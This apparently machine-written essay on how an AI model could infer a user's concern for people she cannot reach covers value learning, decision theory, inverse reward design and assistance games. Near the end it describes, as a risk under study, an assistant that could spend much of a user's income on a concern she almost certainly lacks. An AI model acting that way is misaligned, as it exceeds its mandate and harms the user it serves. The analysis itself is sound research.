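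The assistant can test other limits on Ana's concern, such as whether she cares only about people she knows. *Identifying social partners through indirect prosociality* (Davis, Carlson and colleagues, 2023) models choices that affect a bystander whom the chooser may never meet. Suppose a tray holds two doughnuts and two cupcakes, and Ana may take two items before a stranger gets the rest. She prefers doughnuts and doesn't know what the stranger likes. If she takes one of each, the stranger is sure to get at least one favourite.

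The first version of the model could not explain why this is considerate, because it treated a second cupcake as worth as much as the first. Under that assumption, a stranger with unknown tastes does equally well on average whatever Ana leaves. Davis and colleagues changed the model so that each additional treat of the same kind is worth less. If the first is worth 2 units on average and the second 1, leaving one of each is worth 4 units to the stranger, while leaving two alike is worth 3. In their experiments, people's judgments of how much someone cared about others closely matched the revised model's predictions.

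If Ana leaves one of each, her concern is not limited to people she knows. The assistant could vary the stranger's nationality, age or species in the same way, but it could not vary whether Ana can reach the stranger.

The hierarchical model would also let the assistant base its guess about Ana on guards and aid workers from her town, who do have power over the camp. But meeting the prisoners may have changed how much these people care about them, as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' account of moral change predicts. In their model, people who become attached to someone adjust their principles to match the feeling. They mention Huckleberry Finn, who comes to value other Black people through his friendship with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. In the simulations, becoming attached to someone outside the cooperative community led a learner to give a high weight to all people, while hating such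 a person lowered that weight. Knowing the prisoners may therefore make a guard care about them more or less than Ana does.

### Inferring values from other values

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) starts with an example that looks much like the problem of the prisoners. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had the chance to show it. Anyone can still guess that he does, and can guess the same about a complete stranger. People want to avoid scorpions because they want to avoid being hurt. An AI that knew people want to avoid being hurt, and knew what they believe about scorpions, could infer that they want to avoid scorpions.

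His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

The first term, r(o), is the intrinsic value of o, meaning how much the person values it for its own sake. Each Impact term is the difference o makes to the expected value of some other outcome x:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(not x)P(not x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | not o) + V(not x)P(not x | not o)]

The probabilities are the person's own, and they should reflect what the person thinks o would cause, leaving out mere correlations.

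De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who wants a flu vaccination because she doesn't want flu. Suppose, using invented numbers, that having flu is worth −10 to her, not having it is worth 0, and she thinks vaccination lowers her risk from 40 per cent to 10 per cent. The expected value is −1 with vaccination and −4 without it, so vaccination has an impact of 3. If she places no value on the injection itself, the total value of vaccination is also 3. If she believed she was already immune, both would be 0.

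Someone who sees Miriam get vaccinated can also work backwards and infer that she probably wants to avoid flu. De Font-Reaulx argues that ordinary IRL would miss this, because it might represent vaccination as rewarding to her in itself.

This method works for many outcomes that a person cannot control. Ana has no power over asteroids, but the assistant can infer that she would hate for one to hit her town. It can also infer part of the value she places on the prisoners' release. If she thinks that releasing them would lower the risk of a war from 5 per cent to 4 per cent, and a war is worth −100 to her, the lower risk adds 1 unit to the value she places on the release.

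But the assistant has to learn whether the prisoners' welfare matters to Ana in itself. The formula represents this with r(o), which the learner has to supply. If a happy civilisation is so far away that nothing it does will ever affect anything else Ana values, every Impact term is zero and the formula reduces to V(o) = r(o). The formula therefore doesn't help when her concern is purely intrinsic.

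Ana's intrinsic values may be more general than this suggests, which would give the assistant fewer things to learn but would still leave it unclear whom she cares about. She might value the prisoners' release because it would reduce suffering, and she has a basic wish that nobody should suffer. The assistant could then infer the value of the release from that wish. But it would first have to establish that the wish is about everybody, because a wish that nobody within her reach should suffer would explain everything she has done equally well.

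The method also depends on Ana's beliefs, which may be false. De Font-Reaulx raises the case of someone who wants to smoke only because he thinks it is harmless, and leaves open whether an AI should help him smoke. Similarly, if Ana wants the prisoners released only because she wrongly thinks their release would prevent a war, the 1 unit doesn't measure how much the prisoners matter to her.

### How much people differ

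Even people who make large sacrifices for strangers differ in the principles they hold, so the assistant may not be able to fill the gap with what is typical of people like Ana. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 effective altruists (people committed to helping impartially and to doing as much good as possible with what they give), 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger, and 176 members of the general public with similar backgrounds.

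Both altruistic groups had wider moral concern than the public, on a scale running from family and friends to outsiders, animals, plants and villains. Both agreed more strongly than the public did that people should help wherever help is most needed, and the effective altruists agreed most strongly. The effective altruists were more willing than the other two groups to accept harm to a few people for the sake of many.

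An organ donor and an effective altruist may both look very generous but hold principles that lead to different conclusions about distant strangers. The donor has made a great sacrifice for one stranger, but that doesn't show how the donor would treat a million strangers.

The organ donors scored higher than the other two groups on one measure of group loyalty. In all three groups, people who scored higher on this measure tended to favour more impartial and more effective help, while people more loyal to family tended to favour less impartial and less effective help. An assistant that took Ana's devotion to her neighbourhood as a sign of indifference to foreigners could easily be wrong.

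These results are average differences in what people endorse on questionnaires. They could help the assistant choose a prior for Ana, but the prior should be broad, particularly if the assistant knows only that she is kind to her neighbour.

### Treating reach as irrelevant

Each way of extending Ana's concern to the prisoners relies on the assumption that she gives equal weight to two beings who differ only in whether she can affect them. Under that assumption, the assistant can estimate the weight she gives someone she can help and use it for a similar person she can't.

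This is plausible because if Ana found the keys to the camp tomorrow, nothing about the prisoners would have changed, and most people would find it odd to say that their suffering had only then begun to matter. She may still think she has a duty to help only those she can help, but she can hold that view and care equally about people she cannot help.

But the assumption is about what Ana cares about, so evidence could count against it, such as a sharp change in her concern when she gains power over someone. The assistant could ask her how much the prisoners matter to her, then see what she does if she later gets a say in how the camp is run. If her actions gave them much more weight than her answer did, that would suggest that power itself affects her concern. This only holds if she answered honestly and had not met the prisoners in the meantime, since meeting them might also explain the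 change.

The assistant could also offer Ana choices that help similar strangers by different amounts, and check whether the weight she gives to each unit of their welfare changes as her influence shrinks. If the weight were 0.4 when she could help by 10 units, 0.3 at 5 units and 0.1 at 1 unit, the assistant could not safely assume that it would still be 0.4 when she could not help at all.

A falling weight would be stronger evidence than a steady or rising one, because any unnoticed pleasure Ana takes in being kind inflates the estimate more as her influence shrinks. She could appear to care as much as ever about people she can barely help, even if her real concern for them was falling.

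The test also becomes impractical as her influence gets smaller, since it needs a hundred times as many choices when her influence is a tenth as large. At some point the assistant would have to stop measuring and guess how the trend continues as her influence falls to zero.

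## Beings that no action can reach

Ana has a little influence over the prisoners, but none over beings who are causally out of reach, such as the dead. An observer should ask whether there is a fact about how much she cares about such beings before trying to discover it.

### Whether such preferences exist

Some economists treat a preference as only a pattern in a person's choices. On the strictest version of this view, something that no choice could reveal is not a preference. Suppose two versions of Ana would choose alike in every situation they could ever face, but one hopes a civilisation in a distant galaxy is flourishing and the other doesn't care. On the strict view they have the same preferences, and the assistant on Ana's phone could learn all of them from her choices alone.

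Aristotle's distinction between choice and wish in the *Nicomachean Ethics* counts against this view. People choose only what they think their own efforts could bring about, but they can also wish for things their efforts could not, such as a particular athlete's victory.

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the ground that take a deep interest in the local weather. They have thoughts, feelings and desires, but no ability or tendency to behave in any way, so they can't even cheer as a spectator can for an athlete. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees with Strawson that the story undermines the idea that wanting is a disposition to act. A defender of that idea could answer that the story assumes the creatures want things, which is the point in dispute.

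Grief is a more persuasive example because it is real. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, notes that bereaved people want someone back while knowing that nothing will achieve it. Their grief usually affects their behaviour in other ways, though, so Milligan also looks for a desire that need not affect behaviour at all. He imagines a man whose friend theorises that a strange substance on a distant planet is water. The man has no interest in the planet, but he wants his friend to be right, so he wants the substance to be water. Milligan calls this "borrowed seriousness". An observer has to watch for this, since Ana might want the distant civilisation to flourish only because a friend predicted that it would.

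The obvious reply is that these people would act if they believed they could, so they have a disposition to act. Milligan thinks this stretches the idea of a disposition too far, because by similar reasoning he has a disposition to create universes whenever he turns into a god who likes creating them. But coming to believe that one can help is a much smaller change than becoming a god. We can sensibly ask what Ana would do if she thought pressing a button would have spared the victims of the Black Death. Anyone who accepts her answer as evidence has given up the strict view, however, because she will never face that choice.

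Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, has argued that preferences can't just be patterns of choice, because choices also depend on beliefs, as when someone leaves out food for a ghost. Owens (2014) defends the view that to have a desire is to be disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways. This view seems the most useful for the assistant, because Ana's thoughts and feelings about distant beings can differ even when her choices don't, and she can describe them.

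### Ranking acts and ranking propositions

The same disagreement appears in the mathematics of decision theory. Leonard Savage's theory, from *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), ranks acts. An act f leads to a consequence f(s) in each state of the world s, and its value is the average utility of those consequences, weighted by the probability of each state:

Σ P(s)u(f(s))

If the state includes how a lost civilisation fared, an additive concern for it cancels when Ana compares acts, as her concern for the prisoners did. Savage could instead have treated the civilisation's fate as part of the consequence, but then Ana would have to rank acts that give the civilisation different fates, and nobody can perform such acts.

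Richard Jeffrey's theory, from *The Logic of Decision* (1965), ranks propositions, which are claims that may be true or false. "Ana carries the shopping" is one, and "the lost civilisation flourished" is another. The value of a proposition A is how good Ana would expect the world to be if she learned that A was true:

V(A) = Σ P(w | A)V(w)

where the sum runs over possible worlds w. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the civilisation flourished. Worlds where it did are worth 10 to her on average, and the others are worth 0. She now expects 3, so learning that it flourished would be good news worth 7.

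Jeffrey's theory therefore allows preferences about the past just as it allows preferences about this evening. It doesn't make preferences about the past easier to observe, because Ana's choices show only how she ranks the propositions she can make true. But an act can make a proposition more probable without causing it to be true.

### When distant news changes a nearby choice

Concern for beings out of reach need not cancel if Ana's values aren't additive. An average utilitarian, for example, judges a world by the average lifetime welfare of everyone in it. Suppose that Ana is one, and that she can bring a person with a welfare of 6 into existence. The only other people are 1,000 whom she can't reach. (These numbers are invented, and the sums leave out Ana herself.)

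If the 1,000 people average 5, adding the new person raises the average to 5,006/1,001, or about 5.001. If they average 8, it lowers the average to 8,006/1,001, or about 7.998. Ana will add the person only in the first case, so learning about people she cannot affect changes what she does.

An observer could even use this to estimate a weight. Suppose there are also 100 people nearby who average 4, that the people out of reach average 8, and that Ana counts each person out of reach as a fraction α of a person. The average she cares about is

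(400 + 8,000α) / (100 + 1,000α)

She will add anyone whose welfare is above this figure, which is 4 if α is 0, 6 if α is 0.1, and about 7.6 if α is 1. The observer could offer her chances to add people with different levels of welfare, find the level above which she accepts, and work out α from a handful of choices.

This depends on knowing that Ana is trying to raise the average. Suppose she instead wants any new person to be better off than everyone else. She would still add someone with a welfare of 6 when the others average 5, and refuse when they average 8. But she would be pleased to hear that the distant people were doing badly, whereas an average utilitarian would be sorry.

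Let x be everything Ana can change and z the welfare of beings she cannot affect. If her values are U(x, z), she will make the same choices as someone whose values are U(x, z) + h(z), for any function h. Her response to news about z shows an observer how z affects the value she places on x, but not how much she values z itself, unless the observer already knows what form her values take.

### Ancient Egyptians and imaginary worlds

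Many philosophers find it absurd that news about beings we cannot affect should change what we choose. *On Keeping Things in Proportion* (Lovett and Riedener, 2019) credits Jeff McMahan with first noticing that the study of ancient Egypt mattered to average utilitarians, and Derek Parfit with making the point well known. If the Egyptians were much happier than historians believe, a child born today with an ordinary happy life might lower the average, which would give an average utilitarian a reason not to have the child.

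This is an objection to average utilitarianism as an account of what people should value, but the assistant has to learn what Ana does value. The objection still offers a useful hint, because few prospective parents look into how well the ancient Egyptians lived before deciding whether to have a child. If Ana understands the argument and the news about the Egyptians doesn't affect her choice, she is probably not an average utilitarian. She may still care about the Egyptians, since an additive concern for them would not affect her choice either.

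Lovett and Riedener explore a different way distant beings might matter. On their view, how much it is fitting to care about something depends on its share of everything that matters in the universe. Saving one woman from a famine seems less important after one learns that millions are starving. But everything else Ana could do shrinks in importance by the same proportion, so the news doesn't change which of her options matters most. If she were Boltzmann-rational and her feelings worked this way, hearing about a vast happy population would make the differences between her options seem smaller, so she would choose more erratically, which an observer could easily attribute to tiredness.

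Christian Tarsney's *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* shows that average utilitarianism can also make an impartial person look selfish. Ava, an average utilitarian, can take 1 unit of welfare for herself or give 1,000 units to each of 1,000 others, a total of a million units. Based on a cautious count of mammals since the dinosaurs died out, she believes that 10¹⁸ beings have ever had welfare. Helping the others would then raise the average by 10⁻¹².

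But Ava also thinks there is a one in a billion chance that solipsism is true and she is the only being that exists. In that case, her 1 unit would raise the average by 1. Multiplied by the chance that solipsism is true, this comes to 10⁻⁹, a thousand times the value of giving the million units away. She therefore keeps the unit for herself.

An observer who assumed that Ava's values were additive would conclude that she gives every other person a weight of less than one in a million, when she actually gives everyone the same weight. She would choose the other way if she thought that fewer than about 10¹⁵ beings had ever lived, so her apparent selfishness depends on how many animals she thinks died long before she was born. Tarsney concludes that one must reject average utilitarianism, pair it with a special theory of decisions under risk, or accept that it supports egoism.

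Bostrom (2011) argues in *Infinite Ethics* that if the universe contains infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones, nothing anyone does changes the total or average happiness. Someone who compared worlds by total happiness would then have no reason to prefer ending a famine to causing one. If Ana hears that the universe is probably infinite and still carries her neighbour's shopping, she isn't comparing totals. She may compare only what differs between her options, or she may care only about the part of the universe she can affect, and both would explain her behaviour equally well.

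### Choices as evidence about other agents

Someone who cares about distant places might also treat her own choices as evidence about what people there will do. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) introduces the idea with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty players who can't communicate receive the same letter, which tells them that they think alike about this kind of problem. Each must reply with C, which gives every other player $2, or D, which gives the player who sends it $5. Each player cares only about her own money. They get $5 each if everyone sends D and $38 each if everyone sends C.

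Suppose Ana is playing. Her reply doesn't cause the others' replies, but they reason as she does, so her sending C would be evidence that they will too. The probability that each of them sends C is higher by c if she sends C than if she sends D. Sending C costs her $5, but she expects 19 × $2 × c, or $38c, more from the others if she does. C is therefore better if c is above 5/38, or about 0.13.

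Oesterheld argues that people who care about distant parts of a very large universe are in a similar position. Such a universe probably contains many agents who think as they do but want different things. In his example, someone cares only about reducing suffering, and little suffering remains where she lives. She can either reduce it by 1 more unit or create a happy society full of art and science. The society has no value to her, but it is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere with other values. Elsewhere, a lover of art lives among people who are suffering and could help them while giving up little art. If the first agent creates the society, that is evidence that the art lover will help.

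Neither agent can repay the other or find out what the other did. But the argument works only for someone who cares about suffering she can't reach. Suppose Ana is the first agent, and let λ be the weight she gives a unit of suffering on the art lover's planet relative to a unit nearby. If the art lover can relieve 100 units, and Ana's creating the society makes that more likely by c, it is worth doing when

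100cλ > 1

If c is 0.1 and Ana creates the society, her choice here shows that λ is above 0.1. This puts a lower limit on her concern for beings she can never affect, provided that she reasons in this way and the observer knows what she thinks c is.

Researchers now call this idea evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview*, the group did some of the work on ECL but does not currently consider it a priority.

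A causal decision theorist would reject the whole argument. Ana's reply can't change what the other 19 players send, and whatever they send, she ends up $5 richer by sending D. She also can't affect whether the art lover helps, so she should relieve the 1 unit of suffering she can reach. On this view, creating the society to get good news about a distant planet is like staying away from the doctor because people who never see one tend to be healthy.

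Philosophers disagree about this. In the best-known test case, Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. Oesterheld cites a 2014 survey in which about 30 per cent of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends, and about 20 per cent favoured taking only the closed one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour both. Oesterheld finds the arguments against causal decision theory more convincing. The assistant needs to know which theory Ana follows, but it doesn't need to settle which is right.

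### Inferring values with the wrong decision theory

Suppose Ana creates the society, and let α be the weight she gives to art and science for their own sake. The table shows two explanations, with invented numbers.

| | Causal reasoner | Evidential reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on art and science (α) | 0.02 | 0 |
| Weight on distant suffering (λ) | 0 | 0.2 |
| How much her choice raises the chance of help (c) | Ignored | 0.1 |
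| Value of creating the society | 100 × 0.02 = 2 | 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 |
| Value of relieving nearby suffering | 1 | 1 |

The evidential reasoner and the causal reasoner both create the society. If Ana is an evidential reasoner and the observer takes her for a causal one, the observer will conclude that she loves art and will learn nothing about her concern for distant suffering. An AI that relied on this conclusion would keep producing art even when that gave no evidence of help elsewhere, and Ana would get nothing she wanted. If the observer instead takes the causal reasoner for an evidential one, the observer will wrongly conclude that she cares about distant suffering.

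Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, gives a rough idea of how big the error could be. He compares benefiting our own values by x units with benefiting the values of a random distant civilisation by 1 unit. Let f be the average overlap between our values and theirs. Leaving ECL aside, helping the random civilisation is worth f, so we should help ourselves only if x is above f. With ECL, the threshold becomes

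f + (1 − f)(b/a)

Here a measures how strongly our choices are evidence about what civilisations that share our values do, and b measures the same for civilisations that don't. Finnveden guesses that f is about 0.18 and b/a is about a third, which gives a threshold of about 0.45. An observer who saw someone switch at 0.45, and assumed that person was reasoning causally, would overestimate the overlap in values by a factor of 2.5.

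Finnveden calls his numbers terrible, and suspects that with more thought he would put the factor between 1.5 and 10. The structure of the formula matters more here. Concern for others' values and evidential reasons for helping them roughly add, so an observer can infer only their sum from a choice.

An observer can tell the two motives apart by giving Ana information about the other agents. In one of Oesterheld's variations on the game, a postal worker with an excellent record of predicting replies tells each player that most of the others will send D. Ana's own reply is now hardly any evidence about theirs, so if she was cooperating only for her own money, she will switch to D. If she values a dollar for another player at more than 13 cents for herself, she will still send C.

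Evidential reasoners who follow whatever policy they would have committed to before hearing the news are an exception, because they would keep cooperating too. Also, no one can tell Ana what distant civilisations have chosen, so the observer would have to learn from games on Earth how she reasons, and then assume that she reasons the same way about other galaxies.

### Wanting to make a difference

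Some people help everyone they can without caring how anyone else fares, because what they want is to make a difference. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, contrast this with benevolence, which is a desire that the world be better. In the sense that matters most here, the difference an act makes is how much better the world goes than if the agent had done nothing:

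difference made = G(act) − G(nothing)

Since G(nothing) is the same whichever act Ana picks, maximizing the expected difference leads to the same choices as maximizing expected goodness. But Ana makes no difference to beings she cannot affect, so if she cares only about the difference she makes, their welfare doesn't matter to her.

Some choices do distinguish benevolence from a desire to do good oneself. Greaves and colleagues describe a case in which a child is drowning and there is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah is the better rescuer, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one who does good. A benevolent person would have let Abdullah go, so Jacinta's choice shows that she cares about her own direct part in the rescue.

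An agent's attitude to risk can also help show whether he cares about the world as a whole or only about the difference he makes. Suppose Mustafa has $1,000 to give and is choosing between a charity that provides bednets and one that treats worms. He expects the bednets to do slightly more good, but thinks each charity has a 50 per cent chance of doing none. Splitting his gift might lower the chance that he achieves nothing to 25 per cent. This gives him a reason to split it if he dislikes risk in the difference he makes, but if he cares about the world as a whole, avoiding risk gives him no similar reason to split such a small sum.

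In another example, two donors can each choose a safe project that saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one that saves either none or four. The risky projects are linked so that whenever one saves nobody, the other saves four. If both donors choose the risky project, they save four lives for certain and do no harm. If each donor fears making no difference, both will choose the safe project, and together they will still save four lives but also do some harm.

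A similar choice could reveal whether Ana cares about the distant civilisation. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be flourishing, in which case the goodness of the whole world is 10, or to have died out, in which case it is 0. This example is adapted from a coin-toss example by Greaves and colleagues.

| | Civilisation flourishing | Civilisation gone |
|---|---|---|
| Ana does nothing | 10 | 0 |
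| Project A | 20 | 10 |
| Project B | 10 | 21 |

Anyone who cares only about how good the whole world is should prefer B, whatever they think about risk. Both projects give a 50 per cent chance of a world worth 10. Otherwise, the world is worth 21 with B and 20 with A. However, A will certainly make a difference of 10, while B will make a difference of 0 or 21. If Ana values a difference of d at √d, A is worth about 3.2 to her and B about 2.3, so she picks A. She would also pick A if she disliked risk and cared only about people within reach.

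Picking B would be weaker evidence, because a difference-maker who doesn't mind risk would pick it too. The observer could follow up with two projects that each have an even chance of adding 10. One succeeds only if the civilisation is flourishing and the other only if it is gone. A difference-maker has no reason to prefer either. Someone who dislikes risk in the total value of the world will prefer the second, because it guarantees a total of 10, while the first leads to either 20 or 0. The projects would have to depend on something that also affects the civilisation, such as how easily intelligent life arises, so opportunities to run this test will be rare.

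Someone who wants to make a difference can have preferences that no choice would reveal. Greaves and colleagues describe Jon, who hears of a landslide in a nearby town. If it is severe, his help will save six people and 14 will still die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. He joins the rescue either way, but he hopes that the landslide is severe, because he will save more people. Letting him decide how bad it is wouldn't reveal this hope. He would choose the mild landslide, because the extra deaths in a severe one would then count against the difference he made.

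Asking Ana to imagine having power over the distant civilisation has the same problem. She would help if she had always cared about it, but also if she only wanted to make a difference and now had the chance. A more informative question is whether she would be glad to hear that the civilisation was flourishing without her.

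## What an AI should do when the weight remains unknown

An assistant that can help people Ana can't may have to decide whether to do so, without knowing how much she cares about them. It can't avoid the decision by doing nothing, since that is one of the options.

### One decision under three rules

Suppose the assistant can give some distant people 100 units of welfare in total by lowering Ana's own welfare by 4 units. It thinks the weight she gives their welfare is equally likely to be 0 or 0.1. Judged by her values, helping is worth −4 if the weight is 0, and 0.1 × 100 − 4 = 6 if it is 0.1.

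An assistant that maximizes expected value will help, because the average of −4 and 6 is 1, and doing nothing is worth 0. An assistant that guards against the worst case won't help, because Ana might lose 4 units and get nothing she values in return.

The assistant could also ask her first. Suppose she loses 0.5 units from the interruption and answers truthfully. Half the time she cares and gains 6, and the rest of the time the assistant does nothing. Asking is therefore worth 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, more than either of the other rules.

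Asking can be worthwhile even if people exaggerate. If e is the probability that an indifferent Ana would claim to care, asking is worth 2.5 − 2e, which is more than 1 when e is below 0.75. But the assistant has little evidence about e, since nothing Ana does would expose an exaggeration.

If the assistant can't ask, its decision under the expected-value rule depends on the prior. Helping is worthwhile if the average weight is above 0.04, and here it is 0.05. Ana's past behaviour can't change that average, so whoever programmed the prior has in effect made the decision for her. The problem gets worse as the assistant's power grows. If it could provide 10,000 units at the same cost, a one in a thousand chance that Ana values these people's welfare as much as her own would justify helping. An assistant that followed this rule could spend much of her income on a concern she almost certainly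 doesn't have.

### Uncertainty about what the designer left out

Engineers face a similar problem when a robot meets something they never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) gives the example of Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to cross only dirt and grass, so her reward function penalizes grass and leaves out lava. If the robot takes the function literally, it will drive through lava.

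Inverse reward design (IRD) treats the reward function Alice wrote, called the proxy, as evidence of what she wants. It assumes that she probably chose a proxy that produces good behaviour in the environment she had in mind:

P(proxy | true weights w) ∝ exp(β × Σ wᵢFᵢ)

Here Fᵢ is the amount of feature i the robot would expect to encounter in the training environment if it followed the proxy, and β measures how good Alice is at designing reward functions. The robot combines this formula with a prior to calculate the probability of each set of true weights. Since the training environment contains no lava, F for lava is 0 whichever proxy she writes. Her proxy therefore gives no information about the true weight of lava, just as Ana's choices give none about her weight for the prisoners.

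The robot draws a sample of possible weights and picks the route that does best under the worst of them. If it maximized expected reward instead, it would treat lava as having its average weight and ignore the uncertainty. In simulated tests, the training map had no lava and the new maps were 5 per cent lava. Robots that used IRD avoided the lava much better than robots that took the proxy literally, even when they had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava.

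IRD did less well when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because none of those labels fits lava. An assistant could fail in the same way if it described every contract only by its price, quality and delivery date. That description would not show that a contract affected a distant town, so the assistant would have no reason to be cautious.

Two papers from 2018 extended the method. *Active Inverse Reward Design* requires only that the robot can do Bayesian inference over the possible rewards, so the true reward need not be a weighted sum of features. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* lets a designer write a separate reward function for each of several environments, then combines them as evidence about a single true one. This would help the robot learn about lava only if one of the environments contained it.

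### What counts as caution

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case planning has a limitation, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid "a giant pot of gold". For Ana's assistant, both options could be bad by her standards. If she cares about the distant people, doing nothing leaves them without help she would have wanted them to have.

The appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* shows that the cautious choice depends on what the robot compares its options with. If one option is scored as zero, the robot chooses it unless another option is better under every possible weight. The table applies this to the assistant's decision. In the last row, the distant people's welfare is −500 without help and −400 with it.

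| How the assistant scores its options | Worst case if it helps | Worst case if it does nothing | Cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with doing nothing | −4 | 0 | Do nothing |
| Compared with helping | 0 | −6 | Help |
| By total welfare, with α as the weight | −44 | −50 | Help |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points for reward. Giving the robot's starting position a reward of zero makes the robot stay there when it is very unsure. Giving the average features of the training environment a reward of zero makes it try to do what it would have done in that environment. The second choice worked best. They think this is because the new maps were similar to the old one, and they expect the right choice to vary with the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) still lists several ways of being cautious, including comparison with a chosen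 baseline.

If the baseline is doing nothing, a cautious assistant acts as if Ana cares about the townspeople when it might harm them, and as if she doesn't when it might help them. For example, it will refuse the contract that benefits her at the distant town's expense, because that contract is worth −7 if her weight for the townspeople is 0.1. This difference comes from the choice of baseline, and the assistant has no evidence that Ana agrees with that choice, even though many people would accept a stronger duty to avoid harm than to help.

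### Sharing a goal that only the user knows

If asking is so useful, the AI's design should give it a reason to ask. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a model that does this, now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a prior over possible reward functions and learns from what the human does. It learns to satisfy the human's desires without adopting them, so a robot that sees someone make coffee every morning learns to make coffee for that person without wanting to drink it.

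The human also has a reason to teach. In one example, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49 and she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would take this as a sign that she much prefers staples, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

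The person's small action has a large effect because the robot responds to it. Such actions could reveal concerns that Ana's ordinary behaviour can't. Suppose the assistant offers to spend 5 units of her money on the legal appeal that would raise the prisoners' welfare by 40. Her answer determines whether the assistant funds the appeal, so her concern for the prisoners can now affect her choice. If she believes the offer and accepts for the prisoners' sake, her weight for them is at least 5/40, or 0.125. If she refuses because the appeal costs too much, her weight is below 0.125.

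A large effect also makes the estimate less sensitive to other motives. If Ana gets 1 unit of pleasure from making a generous request, the lower limit on her weight falls only from 0.125 to 0.1. With her letters, just 0.01 units of pleasure shifted the estimate by 1.

Simulations support the idea that people should teach instead of acting as usual. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a simulated human steer a robot around a grid with more than one rewarding area. A human who maximized reward went to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the others. When the human instead chose a route to teach the robot, the route included other good areas too. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots that saw these instructive routes did better afterwards.

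Researchers are making these games more realistic. *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, and notes that most earlier studies allowed about ten or fewer. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated version in which the human's private information can change from round to round, as Ana's priorities might. But even 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals would not help the prisoners if every one of those goals ignored their welfare.

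### When the user doesn't ask

Ana's requests can reveal concern for others only if she knows they exist. If she has never heard of the camp, she won't ask the assistant to help the prisoners, however much she would care if she knew about them.

How the assistant interprets Ana's silence depends on what it expects her to do. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that the robot's belief after an action depends on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. Suppose the assistant starts with a 50 per cent chance that Ana's weight for the distant people is 0.1, and assumes that she would raise the matter 90 per cent of the time if she cared and never if she didn't. When she says nothing, the probability that she cares falls to 9 per cent, and helping now appears to be worth −3.1. But if she doesn't know about these people, she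 would have said nothing either way, and the probability should have stayed at 50 per cent.

The assistant can tell Ana about the prisoners, but it has to decide what to say. "May I spend some of your money on strangers?" and "Shall I leave these people to suffer to save you a little money?" can describe the same decision and may get different answers. The formal game avoids this difficulty by fixing the human's goal at the start, so the robot can learn it but can't change it. Ana, however, may have no settled view about the prisoners until somebody asks her.

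*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects more generally to treating human preferences as basic and modelling people as if they roughly maximized a utility function. If that objection is right, Ana may have no exact α to discover. The assistant could still learn something by asking in several ways, giving her time to think, and checking whether her answer stays the same. If the answer changes with the wording, the assistant shouldn't treat her latest answer as her true weight.

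An assistant that serves many people also has to consider that they may misstate their weights to get the outcome they want. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies robots that try to maximize the total payoff of several people who want different things. Suppose the contract would raise the welfare of each of three users by 3 units and lower the distant town's by 100 in total. Ana's true weight for the town is 0.05 and the other two users' weights are 0. If all three answer truthfully, the assistant calculates a total of 9 − 5 = 4 and signs. If Ana claims a weight of 0.1 instead, the total becomes 9 − 10 = −1 and the assistant refuses. Ana prefers this, because at her true weight the contract is worth 3 − 5 = −2 to her.

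A draft of *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* uses a theorem by Allan Gibbard to show how hard this is to prevent. The result covers rules without randomness, in cases where people care much more about what the robot will do than about what they give up to demonstrate their preferences. Someone can then gain by misleading the robot unless the rule allows only two outcomes or lets one person decide. A yes-or-no vote on the contract has two outcomes, so it gives Ana no reason to exaggerate, but it ignores how strongly each user cares.

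Fickinger and colleagues also examine whether people mislead less when they have to give something up to do it. That possibility is a reason to require people to give up something real when they make a request, as with the 5 units for the appeal.

### Using the user's beliefs as well as the user's values

Even if the assistant knew Ana's weight exactly, it would still need to decide whose beliefs to act on. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, argues in *Policy Alignment* that maximizing a person's utility according to the AI's beliefs is not quite the same as doing what that person would want. He proposes that the AI use the person's prior beliefs as well as their utility, and choose actions that look good from the person's point of view.

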